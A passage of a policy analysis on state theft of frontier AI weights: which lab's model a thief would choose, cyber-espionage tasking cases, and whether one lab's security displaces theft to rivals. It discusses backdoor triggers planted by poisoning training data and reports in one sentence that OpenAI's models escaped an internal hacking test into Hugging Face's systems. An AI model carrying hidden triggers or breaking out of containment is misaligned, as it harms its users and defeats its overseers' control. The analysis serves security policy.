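If a thief also got the developer's software, OpenAI's would probably be the easiest to reuse in China and Google's the hardest. Nvidia still supplied 34% of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, and Huawei 28%, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Anthropic uses several kinds of chip, which suggests its software would also be fairly easy to move. Banerjee thinks an attacker who can steal the weights has probably also stolen many of the developer's technical secrets, which may well include the software.

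Huawei's chips are harder to work with than Nvidia's because their software is much less mature. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Running a finished model is easier. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handles substantial live traffic on the Ascend 950, generating about 138 tokens a second in each conversation.

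That success took close cooperation. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes how DeepSeek adapted six of its software packages to Ascend, and argues that neither company could have done this alone. Anthropic's engineers would not help China run a stolen copy of Claude, but a thief could start from the published code that DeepSeek uses to run Flash on Ascend chips. The more the stolen model's design resembled DeepSeek's, the less of that code the thief would have to rewrite.

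The leading models seem to differ in design. Epoch AI found that the delay before a model starts answering grew roughly in proportion to the input's length for Claude 5 models, but with the square of the length for GPT-5.6. An input ten times as long would therefore make the delay about ten times as long with Claude, and up to 100 times as long with GPT where the squared term dominates. Epoch measured the companies' own services, so the results may not hold on a thief's computers. If they do, a state short of chips might prefer Claude for long documents or long attacks even if GPT had the same score.

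Time spent adapting a model also reduces its value. If OpenAI's model is a month ahead of Anthropic's but takes a month longer to get running, the thief gains nothing by choosing it.

The code that runs around the model matters less. To work as an agent, a model needs a program that gives it tools, returns the results and lets it continue. According to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, DeepSeek designed V4 to work with several such programs, including Anthropic's Claude Code, so this code isn't tied to one company's model. Claude Code's source code also leaked in spring 2026. A thief might get slightly worse results without the developer's latest tools, but that is a weak reason to prefer one company's weights over another's.

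### Hidden triggers and secret passphrases

A stolen model may work perfectly in tests and still behave badly in some situations, so a thief would share the Chinese fears of political bias and hidden triggers that Lohn describes. A trigger is a word or situation that makes the model act differently from usual. Lohn cites research in which 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant one.

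Lohn also mentions that the security company CrowdStrike found that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. This doesn't prove that anyone planted the behaviour, but a thief has to fear that a stolen American model might write flawed code once it detected that its user was the Chinese military. Ordinary tests might not reveal this.

The secret passphrase that Banerjee suggests for proving a theft is also a trigger. The developer would enter it into any public service it suspected of using stolen weights and look for the secret answer. This test would be a serious risk for a state that gave the model to a company with public customers, but almost useless against a military unit that kept its copy private, because the developer could never send the phrase. Using the stolen model only to train a new one would also reduce the risk, since the new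 model is unlikely to learn the secret answer unless its training material contains it.

Most of these worries apply to all American developers. Any developer that trains on web text might pick up a trigger an outsider planted, and any of them could add a passphrase. They also all have a good reason not to plant harmful triggers, because paying customers normally use the same weights and anyone who discovered the trigger could use it against those customers.

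Anthropic may look slightly more suspicious to an attacker than other developers do. According to Lohn, its leaked code included a subroutine for poisoning models trained to copy its product. That subroutine was a defence against distillation, so it is not evidence of a trap in Claude's own weights, but a cautious Chinese official might still wonder what other defences Anthropic had built.

Distrust can make a rival's model a worse substitute even when the attacker distrusts every company's models equally. Suppose two stolen models would be 8 and 6 points better than the state's fallback, for a substitution ratio of 0.75. If the need to check them for triggers reduces each model's advantage by 2 points, the ratio falls to 4/6, or 0.67. The fallback needs checking too, but a Chinese agency may trust a Chinese model more readily.

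A state can reduce the risk by having a second model check the first one's work, since models from different developers are unlikely to share a trigger. This gives the state a reason to steal from two companies, but only a modest one, because a free model could do much of the checking.

### States with few chips

China can run any of the American models, so its choice depends mainly on capability unless it wants thousands of copies. In that case, the number of chips each copy needs becomes important. A model that needed half as many chips for the same work could do twice as much on a fixed number of chips, which could outweigh another model's lead of a few benchmark points.

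A state with little hardware faces a different choice. If it had only one server with 1,128 gigabytes of memory, Kimi K3.1 Pro would not fit even at half a byte per parameter, so the state would have to fall back on a smaller free model. The table uses the early November scores (174 for the leader, 169 for its rival and 166 for the best free model) and assumes that the smaller free model scores 156.

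| State | Fallback | Gain from leader's model | Gain from rival's model | Substitution ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | 166 | 8 points | 3 points | 0.375 |
| One server, both stolen models fit | 156 | 18 points | 13 points | 0.72 |
| One server, only the rival's model fits | 156 | None | 13 points | The rival's model is now the preferred one |

Because the small state has a weaker fallback, it gains more from stealing either model, and it loses a smaller share of that gain by taking the second-best one. But if the leader's model is too big to run on the state's server, it can't substitute for a model that fits. The state may then prefer a smaller model from the same developer, or from a company that a richer thief would ignore.

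One or two more servers could solve this problem, if the state can get them. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has postponed worldwide sales of its AI chips. TechNode reported on 1 December that Huawei was bringing its Ascend 950 cloud service to overseas markets, so a state without chips might be able to rent them, but it would then have to put the stolen weights on a Chinese company's computers.

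## Which attackers are tied to one particular company?

Chip shortages and fears of hidden triggers can change which model a capability seeker prefers, but the seeker will still accept more than one. A company-tasked attacker has orders that only one company's files can satisfy. The wording of those orders can tie the attacker to a company that their superiors care little about.

### How a question becomes an order

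Intelligence agencies start from a requirement, something the government wants to know or have. An agency turns the requirement into a tasking, an order to a unit or contractor to get particular things. Suppose Chinese leaders ask how much damage American AI models could do to China's power grid. The Ministry of State Security could order a team to steal a model that can carry out long attacks on industrial networks, so that Chinese engineers can test it. Several American models might meet that need. The ministry could instead order the team to copy Anthropic's own test results for Mythos, which would leave only one company to attack.

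The leaders asked the same question both times. In the second case, the team has to get into Anthropic, but its government doesn't have to, because it could get the answer through a different operation.

The best public evidence of how hackers get their orders comes from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacks for the Chinese government. In February 2024, more than 570 of its files, images and chat messages appeared on GitHub. According to *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), an analysis by Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, i-Soon begins a campaign by choosing targets and goals from the customer's specifications. It then assembles a team and tools, takes the data the customer described, and looks for anything else of use. Its staff tracked operations in a table listing each target's name, the type of data and the kind of access.

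According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* of i-Soon's staff, these customers included at least 43 bureaus of the Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The bureaus sometimes acted independently of one another rather than following a single plan. They paid i-Soon about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and extra for analyzing the contents.

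Some orders could be met only by attacking one particular organisation. In July 2018 a police ministry officer told i-Soon to break into email accounts at a Texas group that promotes religious freedom in China, and in June 2020 an officer ordered another attack on the same group.

At other times i-Soon picked its targets from a category. In August 2017 two of its employees listed organisations that had criticised the Communist Party, and i-Soon later attacked one of them, a news service funded by the US government. It also sold the Ministry of State Security access to inboxes at Taiwan's foreign ministry, which were attractive because they held messages exchanged with American diplomats. The police ministry was interested in an inbox at India's foreign ministry for the same reason. A customer who wants American diplomatic correspondence can get some from either foreign ministry, though each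 has only its own exchanges with Washington.

Contractors like i-Soon also sometimes attack a victim before any client has asked for the data, hoping that one will want it, according to HarfangLab's *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon’s commercial offering*. The leaked chats show that i-Soon sent customers a sample and handed over the full set if they approved. If they refused, it obtained other data, BfV found. Clients turned down information about NATO's secretary general. But when i-Soon's staff offered access to inboxes at a large American religious organisation, at least one agency responded with further instructions. The hackers then had an order naming that organisation, although they had chosen it themselves.

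### Westinghouse, SolarWorld and the steelworkers

In 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers of Unit 61398, part of the Chinese military, with hacking five companies and a trade union. The charges do not include the officers' orders, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* describes what the officers allegedly took and when, which gives a fair idea of what someone had asked them to take.

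In 2010 Westinghouse was building four AP1000 nuclear power plants in China while negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company, partly over technology transfers. One officer allegedly stole the specifications for the plants' pipes, pipe supports and pipe routing, along with emails from the executives responsible for dealing with the state-owned company. Another reactor maker's pipe drawings would have been of little help with an AP1000, and nobody else's emails would have revealed what Westinghouse was prepared to concede.

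Attackers stole thousands of files from SolarWorld, a solar panel maker, in 2012, at about the time the US Commerce Department found that Chinese manufacturers were selling solar products in America below fair value. The files included information about its cash flow, production lines and costs, and confidential communications with its lawyers about the trade case. A Chinese competitor could have learned something from any efficient manufacturer's cost figures, but the legal advice was specific to SolarWorld's case. A single theft can therefore include both information that attackers could have taken from another company and information that only the victim holds.

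The other victims also had particular dealings with China. U.S. Steel's employees received malicious emails shortly before a preliminary ruling in a trade case against Chinese steel companies. The aluminium producer Alcoa received one about three weeks after it announced a partnership with a Chinese state-owned company, and unidentified intruders later took internal discussions of the deal. The United Steelworkers union, which had no technology to steal, was involved in disputes over Chinese trade practices, and one officer allegedly took emails about its strategies for them.

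Unit 61398 also did work that was not tied to any one company. It assigned another officer to do programming for a Chinese state-owned steel company, including building a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries. That database could have held files from many American producers.

### The COVID-19 vaccine intrusions

In July 2020 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre accused APT29, a Russian intelligence hacking group, of targeting "various organisations" that were developing vaccines in Canada, the United States and Britain. The NCSC's *Advisory* (2020) doesn't name them. The US National Security Agency thought the hackers wanted to speed up Russia's own vaccine rather than sabotage others', according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets*. Data from several laboratories could have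 helped with that, so a team that failed to get trial data from a British developer could have looked for similar data in Canada.

American charges against a Chinese hacker, Li Xiaoyu, describe a similar range of targets. Li allegedly looked for weaknesses in the networks of vaccine researchers in Maryland and Massachusetts in January 2020, then turned in February to a California company that had just announced work on antiviral drugs, and in May to a California diagnostics company (CNN, 2020). But Li and an accomplice worked partly for the Ministry of State Security and partly for their own profit, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*. The list of victims suggests that somebody wanted COVID-19 research in general, but it doesn't establish that the ministry asked for it.

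Prosecutors describe actual orders in the case of Xu Zewei, whom Italy extradited to the United States in April 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, officers of the Ministry of State Security's Shanghai bureau directed Xu to attack universities and scientists working on COVID-19. Prosecutors allege that Xu reported on 19 February 2020 that he had broken into a research university in Texas, and that three days later an officer told him to get into the mailboxes of particular virologists and immunologists there.

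Xu has not been convicted, but if the account is right, the bureau narrowed its order after the break-in. It named people at one university because Xu had already broken into it, and it may not have cared beforehand which university he got into. In an AI theft, a bureau that would accept any frontier model might similarly learn that its team had got into OpenAI and then ask for specific OpenAI files.

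It's also possible that the bureau wanted research from every laboratory it could reach. The laboratories were testing different products, so each set of results could add to the others. Hackers who are told only what subject to target can choose their victims, but the customer may still want research from more than one.

### Why an order might name an AI developer

An AI developer has several things besides model weights that could lead an agency to name it in an order. How closely each one ties the attacker to the company depends on who else has it.

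**Unreleased plans and methods** are the closest equivalent to Westinghouse's emails. A foreign government could learn only from OpenAI's files when OpenAI means to release its next model or what it would accept in a negotiation. A training method may also be known to only one company, though sometimes its rivals know it too.

**Undisclosed software flaws** are a newer reason to target a particular company. Lohn told the congressional commission in April that AI companies have a backlog of thousands of newly found flaws. Anthropic had not released its full list, partly because there were more than it could handle. A state with that list could exploit the flaws before anyone fixed them.

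This reason ties an attacker to Anthropic less than it seems to. Companies that search the same popular software with similar models will probably find many of the same flaws. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each have 1,000 undisclosed flaws, 600 of them in common, and that all the flaws are equally useful. A state that wants new ways into foreign networks would gain as much from either list, and after stealing one, it would gain only 400 new flaws from the other. If it wanted flaws in one particular program, it could also break into the organisation that maintains it, which may already have received reports of those flaws.

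A spy agency worried about its own operations would find the same list much harder to replace. If Chinese hackers rely on a secret flaw in an American router, their superiors will want to know whether Anthropic has found it and will soon get it fixed, and they can't learn that from OpenAI's list.

**Customers' data** may become more valuable as businesses adopt AI. Lohn uses the example of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. Stolen blueprints are not enough to build one and keep it running, because engineers need decades of experience to fix what goes wrong. Companies are now writing this experience down so that AI agents can use it. If a manufacturer gave this material to Claude, some of it might be on Anthropic's servers, but none would be on Google's. An attacker who failed to steal it from Anthropic would have no reason to try another AI developer, because the alternative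 target is the manufacturer itself.

**Government work** can tie an attacker to one company or leave a choice of several. If a single developer builds a system for a military agency, a spy can get the details only from that developer, its suppliers or the agency. But The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the White House has promised to share intelligence about Chinese copying with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A Chinese intelligence service looking for that information might find it at any of the three. Spies look for government secrets in private firms too. Xu's group allegedly broke into a law firm with a Washington office and searched its mailboxes for terms including "MSS", the initials of the group's own ministry.

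**Sabotage** requires an attacker to reach the company it wants to slow down. If OpenAI were far ahead, damaging its training runs could set back the whole American frontier, while damaging a weaker company's would achieve little. With OpenAI and Anthropic roughly level, crippling either one would leave the United States with the other's model, which is nearly as good. So when two developers' weights are close substitutes for a thief, a saboteur who wants to hold back the frontier has to hit both. An attacker who wants to silence or punish one organisation only has to hit that organisation. In December 2016, for example, i-Soon temporarily shut down the website of a New York newspaper opposed to the Communist Party, on the orders of a police ministry officer.

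**Leverage in a dispute** probably made SolarWorld's legal files worth stealing. Anthropic is now in a public dispute with Alibaba and Moonshot, which it accuses of copying Claude. An official preparing China's response would want to know how Anthropic identified the accounts and how strong its evidence is, and Google's files would not help with that. There is no public sign that anyone has tried to get this evidence from Anthropic, but the motive resembles one American prosecutors have already described.

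### The Google engineer

An engineer named Linwei Ding carried out the theft of Google's chip documents that Thiergart cites, and the case has since gone through an American court. According to Courthouse News, Ding uploaded files containing trade secrets to a personal cloud account in spring 2023. The files ran to thousands of pages and included hardware blueprints and details of the software Google uses to train large language models.

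In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that Ding intended the theft to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of such evidence but let the theft convictions stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports.

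Chhabria had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, a company he was forming in China, according to a June order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Prosecutors did have some evidence of an official connection. PYMNTS reports that the judge let the espionage charges go to trial because of an internal company memo about working with Chinese public universities and local governments. But even then, Chhabria doubted that Ding wanted to help China rather than take advantage of an opportunity it offered.

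On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

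The case therefore doesn't prove that a state ordered the theft of AI secrets. It doesn't rule out a state connection either, because the judge found only that prosecutors had failed to prove one element of the charge. Upholding the espionage convictions wouldn't have proved that a state ordered the theft, since the charge depends on what the thief intended or knew, and a thief can intend to help a government that never asked for help. The sanctions don't prove it either, because the US government can impose them without proving its case to a jury.

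Ding's case illustrates another way a thief can be tied to one company. Ding worked at Google and could reach only Google's files. If Google had locked them away, Ding couldn't have copied Anthropic's instead. An intelligence service can be tied to one company in the same way if it would accept any developer's secrets but has recruited an employee at only one. It will order a theft from that company because it has a source there, and it may change the order if the source leaves for a rival.

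### Telling the two kinds of attacker apart

Investigators seldom see an attacker's orders, but they can consider, among other signs, whether another developer's files could have done the same job as the ones the intruder looked for. If so, the intruder was probably a capability seeker. If not, the intruder probably had orders concerning that company.

| What investigators can see | Suggests a capability seeker | Suggests a company-tasked attacker |
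|---|---|---|
| Files the intruder searched for | Model weights, the software to run them, general training methods | Legal advice, contracts, customers' records, emails about one deal |
| Activity at other developers | The same group looks for the same things there | None |
| Timing | Follows the release of a strong model | Follows the company's own deal, lawsuit or public dispute |
| Response to failure | Tries a rival | Keeps trying the same company |

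The files hackers take are the best evidence of whether they were after one particular company. Timing can be misleading. Hackers targeted both Alcoa and the California antiviral company soon after each made an announcement. Alcoa's intruders took discussions of the deal it had announced, but the California company's announcement may only have added it to a list of places doing COVID-19 research.

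Activity at other companies can also mislead. From late 2020, Xu's group allegedly took part in a campaign that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email software and compromised more than 12,700 American organisations. Contractors in such campaigns break into whatever is vulnerable, then look for something to sell. Two AI developers could both be victims even if nobody had ordered an attack on either. An intruder may also enter one organisation to reach another. BfV suspects this explains some apparently random names on an i-Soon list of British targets, which might have offered an easier way into better protected networks.

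Even repeated attacks on one company don't prove that the attackers were ordered to target it specifically. Li and the accomplice often went back to organisations they had already robbed, sometimes years later. They may simply have known those networks well.

The test has a more basic weakness, which is that one service can have both kinds of order at once. Suppose investigators initially think a group is equally likely to be a capability seeker or company-tasked. They also expect 80% of capability seekers to probe a second developer, and only 20% of company-tasked attackers. If they see a second probe, the chance that the group is a capability seeker rises to 80%:

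**0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80**

Now suppose that half of the company-tasked attackers also have an order to get any good model, and therefore probe a second developer as often as capability seekers do. The share of company-tasked attackers who do this rises from 20% to 50%, and the same observation is much less informative:

**0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62**

Having both orders also changes the substitution ratio. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's weights would each give a service 8 units of value beyond its fallback model, the ratio for the weights is 1. If Anthropic's internal files are worth another 8 units to the service and OpenAI's are worth nothing, robbing OpenAI would provide 8 of the 16 units available at Anthropic, a ratio of 0.5. The service would prefer to rob Anthropic but could still gain a good deal by robbing OpenAI instead.

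Superiors can also change a team's orders after it fails. The team sent to copy Anthropic's test results for Mythos has no reason of its own to try OpenAI. But its ministry wanted to know about the danger to the power grid, and after a few months without results, an official might ask for a copy of OpenAI's best model to test instead. Investigators would then see the same hackers move from one company to the other with the same tools.

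## Does stronger security at one developer merely move the theft to another?

If thieves who fail at one developer rob another instead, a company has less reason to make its security better than its rivals'. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each make a similar argument in their policies for handling dangerous models, but they draw different conclusions.

### What the three developers promise

Google DeepMind (2025) makes the claim most directly. On 4 February 2025 it called security a collective-action problem, because "the social value of any single actor's security mitigations will be significantly reduced" unless the whole field applies them. Google also warned at the time that its adoption of its safety protocols might depend on other developers adopting similar ones.

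The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* drops that warning but keeps the claim about social value. Google now recommends a security level, based on RAND's scale, for each dangerous capability, and expects these recommendations to be "of limited social utility" unless the entire field follows them. For a model that could fully automate the work of an AI research team, Google recommends level 4 but adds that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

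For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, Google recommends only "level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google accepts that states might want such a model, but thinks that defenders can adapt to a theft and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much.

Google may also treat a model's security as adequate when it falls below the recommended level, as long as it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities. If three developers at level 3 all applied this test, none would have to reach level 4. Google says its actual security may commonly exceed the recommended levels, but an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, points out that the framework relies on Google's internal judgment, with little external accountability.

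OpenAI's version of the argument has more conditions. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may relax its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

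That clause is poorly suited to theft. If a rival sells a dangerous model without safeguards, a state can use it without stealing anything, which gives the state a better alternative to theft. And if OpenAI's security is only slightly better than its weakest rival's, an attacker seeking capability has a reason to steal from that rival.

OpenAI may soon replace the clause. In the summer of 2026, its models broke out of an internal hacking test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework. It had already begun isolating its research computers more strictly, without waiting for rivals to do the same. The isolation was meant to stop models from getting out, but it should also make their weights harder to steal. OpenAI was still using the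 existing framework to rate its Astra model on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. In February 2026 it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally". Some of them had been unilateral commitments in the earlier policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

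The difference matters most for models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic has said it may be about to meet that threshold. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's level 4. Its own plan includes ambitious research projects on protection against the best-resourced attackers but does not specify a security level.

Anthropic also gives a different reason from Google's. It fears that a developer that paused to improve safety would fall behind, and that those with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Its strictest promise therefore applies when it is ahead. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay its work until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A thief would also have no substitute for Anthropic's model in that situation. But OpenAI's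 public models are roughly level with Anthropic's, so Anthropic would struggle to show such a lead.

### Five assumptions behind displacement

Suppose OpenAI improves its security and Anthropic does not. A theft moves from OpenAI to Anthropic only if five things are true:

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The attacker is a capability seeker | It keeps trying OpenAI or gives up, because Anthropic does not have the files it wants |
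| Anthropic's model is good enough for the purpose | It keeps trying OpenAI or makes do with its fallback model |
| Anthropic is now easier to rob | It gains nothing by moving |
| The attacker can run and trust Anthropic's model | Stealing the weights would bring it little or nothing |
| The attacker was not already attacking Anthropic | Anthropic's risk stays the same, and the attacker's chance of getting at least one model falls |

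The second and third assumptions work together, because an attacker may accept a somewhat worse model if it is much easier to steal. If both operations cost the same, the attacker moves when:

**Chance of success at the rival × substitution ratio > chance of success at the developer that improved its security**

For example, if OpenAI cuts a state's chance of stealing its model from 30% to 10% while the chance at Anthropic stays at 30%, the state moves to Anthropic if Anthropic's model is worth more than a third as much to it as OpenAI's.

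Neither company is clearly easier to steal from at present, since the reviews that Faisal describes put both at or just below level 3. A moderate improvement at either could therefore make the other the easier target. But the other company may improve too. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match any competitor's protection that is much better than its own and that it could adopt at a similar cost. If it kept that promise, such an improvement at OpenAI would make both companies safer. However, Anthropic would not necessarily delay its work to keep the promise, which applies only when it has strong evidence of what the competitor has done. Such evidence is hard to get when companies keep their defences secret.

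The fifth assumption is doubtful for a large state. Constantin describes foreign spies as targeting AI companies in general, and a state can often attack several. If a state attacks both OpenAI and Anthropic, with an independent 30% chance of success at each, it has a 51% chance of getting at least one model. Cutting its chance at OpenAI to 10% lowers this to 37%. The same improvement would not help against a state that attacks one company at a time and considers their models equally good. The state that attacks both is still more dangerous, but better security at one company does more to stop it.

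### Does better security do nothing, or just less than it seems?

People who say that security "just moves the theft" may mean that it achieves nothing, that it achieves less than it seems to, or that it protects the company but not the public. Each claim is true in different circumstances.

The table uses the same example, with a state that can attack only one company. A successful theft from OpenAI is worth 100 to the state, so its expected gain is 30 before OpenAI improves its security. If OpenAI were the state's only possible target, the improvement would reduce that gain by 20.

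| Substitution ratio of Anthropic's model | Company the state attacks afterwards | State's expected gain | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | OpenAI | 10 | 20 |
| 0.375 | Anthropic | 11.25 | 18.75 |
| 0.75 | Anthropic | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | Anthropic | 30 | 0 |

OpenAI's improvement reduces the state's gain unless Anthropic's model is a perfect substitute. For any ratio between a third and 1, the option of stealing from Anthropic makes the improvement less effective, though sometimes only slightly. At a ratio of 0.375, the state moves to Anthropic, but the improvement still achieves 94% of the reduction it would have achieved if the state had nowhere else to go. Evidence that attackers had moved to a rival would therefore not show that the security had been wasted.

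The claim that security protects only the company is also true when the ratio is 1. The state's gain stays at 30, but OpenAI's risk falls from 30% to zero and Anthropic's rises from zero to 30%, because the state switches targets. If displacement were complete, each developer would have a strong commercial reason to be harder to steal from than the other, and competition could push up security at both. This doesn't contradict Google's claim, which is about security's value to society rather than to the developer.

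Google's argument has a different weakness. Suppose the ratio is 1 and Anthropic later makes the same improvement as OpenAI. The state's expected gain then falls from 30 to 10. This benefit depends on both improvements, because Anthropic's would have achieved nothing without OpenAI's, even though OpenAI's brought society no benefit at the time. Low immediate value is therefore a poor reason for the first company to wait, provided that the others are likely to follow.

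Not every developer has to strengthen its security to keep theft from moving elsewhere, although Google writes that its measures would protect society only if all "relevant organizations" provided similar protection. In the July 2026 scores, Anthropic's model had a substitution ratio of 0.97, Google's 0.27 and xAI's zero. If OpenAI and Anthropic had both cut the chance of theft to 10%, a state with a 30% chance at Google could have expected a gain of about 8 there, compared with 10 at OpenAI. It would have had no reason to switch to Google or xAI. Google's models have improved since, so Google may now need to strengthen its security too.

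### When the models are nearly equal

One argument for improving security at a single company is that moving to another target takes time, and models become outdated quickly. Suppose a stolen model starts well ahead of free models and steadily loses its advantage over six months. If a failed operation at OpenAI delays the state by two months, and it then steals an Anthropic model that was already available at the start, it begins with two thirds of the original advantage and has four months left instead of six, which gives it 44% of the total benefit.

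But Anthropic may have a newer model by then. If that model is as far ahead of the free ones as the old model was, the state loses two months of use but otherwise gets the full benefit, and the ageing of the old model hardly matters. This is the more likely outcome when two companies overtake each other every few weeks.

Two months can still be valuable to defenders. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. If defenders spend two more months finding and fixing flaws, any stolen model will have fewer to exploit. This helps even if the two companies' models are equally good, but it helps much less against a state that wants the model for propaganda or surveillance.

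A second argument is that a state that has to settle for a worse model can do less harm with it. This is true in catch-up uses, where value rises with capability, and especially in leader-only uses, where the second-best model is worth little. But the argument depends on a real gap between the models, and in November OpenAI closed its gap with Claude Fable 5.2 in about a week. In a threshold use, the argument fails even with a large gap if both models are good enough. The argument may be stronger for unreleased models, where one company could have a long lead that outsiders can't see.

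The argument that stronger security does more than move the theft is strongest for attackers assigned to a particular company, because no rival has the files they want, however similar the companies' models are. If the target is Anthropic, better security there can protect those files without putting OpenAI at greater risk. Even if the attackers' superiors then order them to steal OpenAI's model instead, Anthropic's secrets remain safe.

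### If security slows the developer down

Anthropic's fear of falling behind raises another problem. If a company slows down to improve its security, a less careful rival could end up with the best model. The model most worth stealing would then be at the less secure company.

The longer the delay, the more serious this is. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026. Even if all its progress had stopped, two weeks at the recent pace of 14 points a year would have set it back about half a point on Epoch's index, too little to matter much to a thief. A six-month pause would set it back 7 points, nearly all of the 8-point lead that the best closed models had over free ones in early 2026. OpenAI's model would then hardly be worth stealing, and the state would have a strong reason to steal from whichever rival had kept going.

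Security also places a continuing burden on developers. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the work it monitors, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in August. This burden is a reason for governments to set the same minimum security standard for every company, so that no developer falls behind by meeting it. In October OpenAI called on governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control.

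### Looking for displacement in practice

OpenAI's August security changes allow a rough test of the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic could compare their records of attempted break-ins. If attackers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, the records should show fewer attempts at OpenAI and more at Anthropic, by the same groups using the same tools. If attempts at Anthropic stayed level, the attackers had probably been targeting both companies already, had not found OpenAI's changes much of an obstacle, or had wanted something only OpenAI has.

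The comparison would be hard to interpret because both companies released stronger models that autumn, which gave attackers new reasons to choose one or the other. Skilled state hackers can also stay hidden for months or longer, so recent records would probably miss some of their break-ins.
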